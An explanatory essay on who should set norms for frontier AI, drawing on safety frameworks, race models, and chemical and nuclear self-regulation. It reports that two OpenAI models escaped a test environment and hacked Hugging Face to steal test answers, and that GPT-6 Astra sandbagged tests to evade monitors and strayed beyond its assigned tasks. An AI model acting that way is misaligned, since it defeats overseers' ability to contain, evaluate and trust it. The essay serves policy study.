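# Who should set the norms for frontier AI: developers, governments or independent experts

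## The decisions at stake and the three claimants

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Few companies train them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five that American rules would need to cover. These companies, known as frontier developers or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A norm is any rule, binding or not, on how people test, release, secure or use a frontier model. So far the developers have written most of the norms for their own models. Governments and independent experts who test models from outside the companies also claim part of the authority to set them.

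Frontier models pose an unusual problem for rule-makers because developers don't program their abilities directly. They train a model on vast amounts of data and then have to test it to find out what it can do, and some of the abilities they find are dangerous. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the risks possibly catastrophic but, for the moment, "speculative and remote". That is out of date for cyberattacks, at least. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that, by the company's own assessment, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step.

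Even what the rules should apply to is open to argument. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that rules should instead cover large developers as organisations, whatever the model or use.

### The decisions in dispute

The quarrel over who should govern frontier AI comes down to six decisions:

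1. Which dangers should developers test for?
2. How much risk is acceptable?
3. When may a developer release a model?
4. Who gets access to it, and in what form?
5. Which uses are off limits?
6. Who checks?

The main AI companies partly agree on which dangers to track. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they track cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research (AI doing the work of building better AI). But their thresholds for action differ in scope and precision, and some companies track dangers that others don't.

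Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. In established industries, risk managers decide how likely and how severe a harm they will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI companies mostly name a capability instead, and commit to adding a particular safeguard if a model reaches it. A capability is easier to test for than the probability of a disaster, but this approach leaves unstated how much risk the company has accepted. Many developers also consider "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. That choice can determine the result, because a model may seem to add little risk compared with a rival's existing product but a lot compared with what a person could do unaided. Technical expertise can't settle which baseline is right, and some researchers want panels that include the public to help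 set the limits.

Releasing a model now involves several decisions, including which safeguards to apply at each stage and who gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for models in research, in use by the company's staff and in use by customers. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company policies and compute-based laws cover what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain that capability.

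The US government has already intervened once in the release of a frontier model. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6 (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

Bans on particular uses have drawbacks too. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous Fable and Mythos models that its filters would keep blocking some harmless work. Whoever decides how strictly to block attackers therefore also decides how many legitimate researchers are blocked.

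### How the companies decide now

Most of the current answers are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and are ready to pause if those protections are not in place. To learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

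Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. In its card of 1 September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It held that view "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

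Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers increasingly build on these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked what the documents commit each company to do. The question is fair because under self-regulation the same company writes the rule, applies it and judges the result.

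### Setting, checking and enforcing

Setting rules, checking compliance and enforcing the rules are different jobs, and calls for "oversight" tend to blur them. Setting a rule means deciding what is too dangerous and what must happen as a result. Checking means finding out whether a developer complied. Enforcing means stopping a breach or penalizing the developer for it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a useful account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what someone does, a competent body can demand reasons, and that body can impose consequences. The first two are checking and the third is enforcement, and an arrangement can easily have either without the other.

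Under a proposed federal framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Just Security notes that regulators in California and New York also lack the power to halt deployment, although both states require developers to disclose their models' capabilities.

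A government can also start enforcing long before it has settled what the rule is. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, a tool for policing trade in sensitive goods, to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Lawfare summarised the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that this amounted to a working "kill switch" with serious due-process problems.

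### One release, step by step

The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows who does which job in practice. In an accident earlier in the summer of 2026, two other OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it tightened its controls.

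By early August Astra was far enough along for serious testing. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the company's safety framework. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help; or
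- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

More evidence came in over the following weeks, and OpenAI published it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that took control of the host computer once the browser opened a malicious file. OpenAI rated Astra Critical,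 the first model it had placed at that level.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In tests with disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI added filters and live monitoring. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards met the required standard, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

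OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, at first reserving its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. In the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the old model and, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also saw Astra stray beyond its assigned task in a minority of cases even when the limits were explicit.

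No outsider had to approve OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review was voluntary and Europe had no check before release. OpenAI had set the rule, done much of the checking and enforced the result on itself. To its credit, it delayed a valuable product and published unflattering findings. It also had reason to be careful, because the US government had pulled a rival's models in June. But if OpenAI's leaders had interpreted the same evidence more favorably, nothing in the ordinary process would have stopped them.

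### What each claimant brings

Developers have the best claim on grounds of knowledge and speed. They hold the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. LawAI describes a "major knowledge gap" between the companies and governments. A writer in City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures, at a time when most voters cannot say which party has the better plan for AI.

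But developers profit from releasing models, and they control much of what everyone else learns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it. She wrote that no policy aimed at frontier risks would have required them to tell even a government agency. OpenAI itself wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about managing frontier risks belong with "representative government", not with companies acting alone.

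Governments have a public mandate and can compel compliance, but they lack speed and information. Astra launched 27 days after the first public warning. The US executive order of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days of voluntary government access to a model before trusted partners receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even a mandatory review would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release.

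The same order also creates a risk of favouritism, because officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models the review covers and help choose the partners who get early access. Tech Policy Press, in *Five questions the US government should answer*, asked whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could say what makes a model "covered". If they can't, they also can't tell whether officials made a decision for security reasons or as a favour. This is a weakness in the design, whether or not any official has exploited it.

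Independent experts offer technical skill and distance from commercial pressure. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. But they are unelected, and they depend on developers to invite them to test. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). UK AISI is a state body, so the episode shows that official status does little to help a tester that has no legal right to access models.

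OpenAI moved the other way in November, when it brought METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These terms matter because a developer that grants access can also restrict it. Evaluators that rely on developers' fees are also dependent on them, because they have to consider how their work will affect the next contract.

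*The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, gives a general reason why no claimant can do everything. Every governor lacks some abilities it needs, so it has to rely on others. The more competent they are, the more leverage they gain, but controlling them more tightly makes them less competent. A government that lets labs test their own models gets expert testing but weak control. If it builds its own laboratory, it gains control but may wait years for comparable skill.

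### Why a race weakens promises

Competition adds to the developers' conflict of interest. Suppose a lab promises to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold until its safeguards are ready. The promise doesn't hurt the lab until its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold and a rival is about to launch. If the lab would then lose customers and investors by keeping its promise, outsiders have little reason to count on it, however sincere the lab's managers were when they wrote it. Theorists had formally modeled this argument well before 2023. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* makes the policy version of the argument, which is that without enforceable common standards, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences.

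One company's good conduct does not solve this problem. Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commended the decision but warned policymakers not to rely on it, because other developers would reach similar capabilities and might choose differently.

Even so, promises have some value. OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks in a crowded market, and Anthropic released new models within days of Astra's launch. But a delay of weeks is weak evidence of what a lab would do if safety required a year.

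Competition has benefits as well as risks. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders credited it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also called for shared safety standards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that common minimum thresholds would reduce the pressure to cut corners by making companies' trigger points comparable and opening them to credible consequences "once an enforcement mechanism exists". Until then, a lab that honours a shared threshold still risks losing business to one that does not.

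## Before 2023: races and self-regulation in theory and in other industries

The worry that rivalry makes AI developers careless is older than frontier models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used a short mathematical model to show that teams can rationally risk a disaster even when all of them would suffer from it. The best evidence on whether an industry can get out of that position on its own comes from the chemical and nuclear power industries.

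### The race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A slight cut in safety can move a team ahead of all the others when µ is small, because the teams are then nearly equal, but seldom changes the order when µ is large.

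Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. Against that, the team might have won anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

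*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from these formulas for µ = 1.5.

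| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. A weak team that neglects safety is then unlikely to beat many rivals. When the importance of capability (µ) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

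The dangerous information in the model concerns capabilities, so the result is not a case against transparency in general. A rule that makes developers publish how they test their models reveals much less to rivals about how close the race is than one that makes them publish how capable those models are. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy hinders the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. They suggested merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

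The percentages mean nothing outside the model, which has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators.

### When rivals might cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, considered those missing institutions. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and wary customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers can't judge how safe a model is, the developer may not know either, and much of the harm falls on third parties. If progress came in a sudden jump, being first might also be worth so much that the risk of a lawsuit would hardly deter developers.

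Cooperation, in their sense, means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else. A firm should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cheats a cooperating rival and *d* if both cheat. Anything that might help has to work through one of these terms. Firms can come to trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less when a rival lets them down, gain less by cheating, or have more to fear from a free-for-all.

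Askell and colleagues recommended correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much the companies' interests conflict, doing joint safety research, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding good conduct or punishing bad conduct. OpenAI had already made a promise of this type in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building AGI (AI with broad human-level ability) first. A rival that believed this could be more careful with less fear that OpenAI would overtake it.

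They acknowledged that their analysis treated safety as a yes-or-no choice and assumed that each firm can see what the other did, whereas real companies may argue over whether anyone broke an agreement, or neglect safety without meaning to. They also acknowledged assuming that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Research on other markets suggests that latecomers often do better, and if that holds for AI, the pressure to race is weaker.

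### An illustration: two firms and a testing decision

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two firms each have a model and can test it fully or briefly. If one firm tests briefly while its rival tests fully, it releases first and earns 100, and the rival earns 20. If both test the same way, each earns 60. A fully tested model has a 2% chance of causing an accident, and a briefly tested one has a 10% chance. Each accident costs each firm 200, whichever firm's model caused it.

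If both firms test fully, each expects to lose 2 × 2% × 200 = 8 to accidents and keeps 52. If both test briefly, each expects to lose 40 and keeps 20. If only one tests fully, each expects to lose 24, which leaves the firm that tests briefly with 76 and the other with −4.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| It tests fully | 52 | −4 |
| It tests briefly | 76 | 20 |

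Testing briefly earns a firm 24 more than testing fully, whatever its rival does, because it brings in 40 of extra revenue and adds only 16 to the firm's own expected accident losses. So both firms test briefly and get 20 each, although each would get 52 if both tested fully. Trust alone does not solve this, because even a firm that is certain its rival will test fully does better by testing briefly.

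An expected penalty above 24 reverses the choice. If inspectors catch 30% of breaches, the fine must exceed 80. If they catch only 10%, it must exceed 240, which is more than twice what the firm could earn by releasing alone and perhaps more than it could pay. Even a large fine can therefore fail to deter breaches if inspection is weak. Lost sales can also serve as the penalty. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe team that is caught loses its sales, and the careful teams share the market. In the example, a 30% chance of losing 100 in revenue would cost a hasty firm an expected 30, enough to deter it if its rival tests fully.

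Suppose the rival is beyond the penalty's reach, perhaps in another country. The firm under the rule still tests fully, because the penalty outweighs the 24. The rival tests briefly and gets 76, while the firm that obeys gets −4. Without any rule, each would have had 20. The public still gains, because the expected number of accidents falls from 0.20 to 0.12. But the obedient firm is worse off than it would be without a rule, so it has good reason to lobby against the rule or move away. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* describes the same difficulty in the chemical industry, where the majority's voluntary compliance may depend on someone coercing the free-riding minority.

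The result depends on how the reward for being first compares with the harm that the hasty firm itself bears. If brief testing brought in less than 16 of extra revenue, or if each accident cost the firm more than 500, full testing would be more profitable even without a penalty. If the firm that caused an accident had to cover its rival's loss of 200 as well as its own, brief testing would still be more profitable by 8. For full testing to be more profitable, the firm would also have to pay for more than 100 of harm to the public.

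The example also assumes that the firms choose only once. Suppose instead that they face the same choice with every new model, and that if either firm cuts its testing short, both test only briefly from then on. A firm that cheats then earns 76 once and 20 in each later round, whereas each firm earns 52 every round if both keep testing fully. Full testing is the better choice if a firm values the next round's earnings at more than about 43% of the present round's. This works only if each firm can find out how thoroughly the other tested and neither expects the next model to settle the contest for good.

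In recent models, a promise could make a difference under some conditions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers choose between always playing safe and never doing so. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium if the never-safe developer's chance of losing everything is below 51.5%, and safe play is the only equilibrium if that chance is above about 92%. In between, either can last. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar middle range, in which two firms may both race or both slow down so that safety work can keep up (pacing). In that range, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to, so a believable promise has some value. Faster safety research favours pacing, but no speed of research eliminates the racing equilibrium.

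### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust even chemical companies with good records, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

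Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work on reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

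King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved its members' environmental performance without formal penalties. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from plants, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved against that standard.

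Members were dirtier to begin with and improved more slowly. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suspected that the programme had become a smoke screen, allowing a poor performer to join, look like everyone else and escape the pressure that its own record would have brought.

The evidence that members did worse is weak. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left partway through. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more accurately. But no version of the analysis found that membership helped. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later studied 3,278 plants and corrected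 for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme.

Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents. In a second study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. This evidence is weaker. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, and members had more accidents than non-members in the raw data, so the estimated reduction depends on the statistical correction. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran plausibly explain that accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many of them by paying attention, whereas cutting pollution takes heavy investment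 and may earn the company nothing. If they are right, the code worked where following it was already close to profitable.

The trade association eventually tightened the scheme. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. Independent certification became mandatory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

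### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators had set up a stricter scheme ten years before Responsible Care. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the main account of INPO as a success.

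The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, to inspect each site. It grades the plants from 1 to 5 and reveals the grades at a closed meeting of all the chief executives, where the head of a badly graded plant has to explain what went wrong. Good grades also lower a plant's insurance premiums. In the 1980s, INPO found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

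Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. The NRC's chair told Camacho (2026), for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns. Nuclear safety improved after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. In a presentation, INPO's James Ellis described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

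The scheme also depends on secrecy. INPO argues that operators would be less candid if it published its reports. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that in about 12 cases over two years the NRC had dropped a planned public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also scaled back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but it recommended that the NRC issue the public notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

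### How far the nuclear conditions hold for AI

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members. They take its threats seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps inspectors on site who must read INPO's evaluations, and can close a plant. King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from Rees, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had no comparable regulator behind it, and antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

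The export controls that Washington used against Anthropic in June 2026 were not based on an agreed safety standard, and there was no inspection body to report breaches. The regulators in California and New York can't halt a release. If an AI version of INPO discovered a serious breach, there would be no American regulator with settled powers to report it to.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, US nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident once the damage exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes INPO's creation more broadly to the industry's recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

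In the two-firm example, making a firm pay for a rival's accidents does not make it more careful, because its decision about its own testing depends only on the accidents it might cause itself. It does give the firm a reason to police the rival. AI developers don't share accident costs in this way, and OpenAI doesn't pay when an Anthropic model does damage. They may face political consequences together, since Washington restricted releases by both companies in June 2026, but a developer can also hope to win a disgraced rival's customers.

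Even in nuclear power, the sense of a shared fate is weakening among newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Young companies have not seen the benefits of membership and are more likely to see it as red tape. A similar scheme for AI would have to attract start-ups, foreign developers and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as the few companies at the frontier.

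**Limited competition** is the condition that AI meets least well. King and Lenox noted that INPO covered few companies and that government regulation restrained competition among them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete directly for customers, staff and investment. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but the closure didn't let a neighboring utility take the lead in the industry. In the example, the 40 of extra revenue for releasing early would have been close to zero for a utility. Safety also tends to pay for a nuclear operator, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Some AI safety work also pays, by making products more reliable, but holding back a finished model usually doesn't.

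King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer sanctions. Their evidence that Responsible Care was failing depended on a law that required members and non-members to report emissions in the same form. AI developers mostly choose what to put in their system cards, and tests of dangerous capabilities are far less settled than measurements of toxic waste. A model can also hide its abilities when instructed to, as GPT-6 Astra did. To repeat King and Lenox's study on AI safety frameworks, researchers would need comparable reports from every developer, including those that had made no commitments.

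## 2023–2024: voluntary promises and how far they were kept

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law on frontier models at the start of 2023, and both governments began by asking the companies for promises. These promises resembled Responsible Care more than INPO, since they covered general practices and did not provide for inspectors.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

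1. have staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
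6. publish the capabilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Parts of the text were specific, such as the requirement that red-teamers give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, and to whether a model could copy itself. But the text did not require companies to act on any test result. A company could find that its model helped people build a weapon, publish the finding and release the model anyway without violating the literal terms of any of the eight promises, although the preamble mentioned a duty to make products safe before release.

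The promises were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they never covered a company that stayed just behind the leader. The White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model in September 2023, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed. Apple joined in July 2024. The promise to build a detailed red-teaming programme applied to "major public releases", which left out models used only by a company's staff.

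The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements. His successor rescinded the order, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place. In 2026 Rost still treated them as what governed the most capable AI systems in practice.

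### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Attending governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and asked frontier developers for more openness, but they set no rules for companies. The summit's more lasting result was a new type of public body, the AI safety institute. Britain and the United States each announced one, now called UK AISI and CAISI respectively. By the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the American institute test their models directly. Governments now had staff who could check a developer's claims, but only with the developer's consent.

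The British government had also asked companies to describe their safety policies. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic presented a policy that it was "unilaterally adopting" and said it hoped every frontier developer would adopt a similar one. OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company released it. That gave an outside company a say over some of OpenAI's releases, although Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor.

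At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and two from the United Arab Emirates, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This made the promise stronger than the White House commitments, which attached no consequence to a bad test result.

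The companies kept control of nearly everything else. Each chose its own thresholds and could base them on a model's capabilities, estimated risk or existing safeguards. It would take advice from its home government "as appropriate". It could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or might increase the danger, and change its approach if it published the reasons. Tech Monitor noted that the signers had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. Separately, 27 countries committed to developing shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

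### How the original safety frameworks worked

Three frameworks existed by the time of the Seoul summit. METR, an independent testing group then called ARC Evals, had introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version four days before the Seoul commitments. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, but this section describes the originals.

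All three tie each dangerous capability to a test and a set of safeguards. Anthropic arranged its rules in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and defined only the next level, ASL-3, in detail. It promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

For example, a model reached ASL-3 for biological weapons if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic measured the increase against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left out rival companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom". A model also reached ASL-3 if extra training for less than 1% of the original training cost could bring out the ability to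 help cause such a catastrophe, because a thief could probably remove a model's safety training for less than that.

Anthropic promised to test for warning signs every three months, and each time a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. Because a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If a model just missed triggering the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next test, and by another factor of 1.5 while staff finished testing, without passing that level. The calculation assumes that staff can tell how far a model is from being dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

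What happened after a warning depended on how well Anthropic had prepared:

- If ASL-3 security was already in place, training could continue.
- If it was not, Anthropic would pause training and investigate.
- If the investigators decided that the test had been too cautious, the company would write a new test, revise the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was ready.
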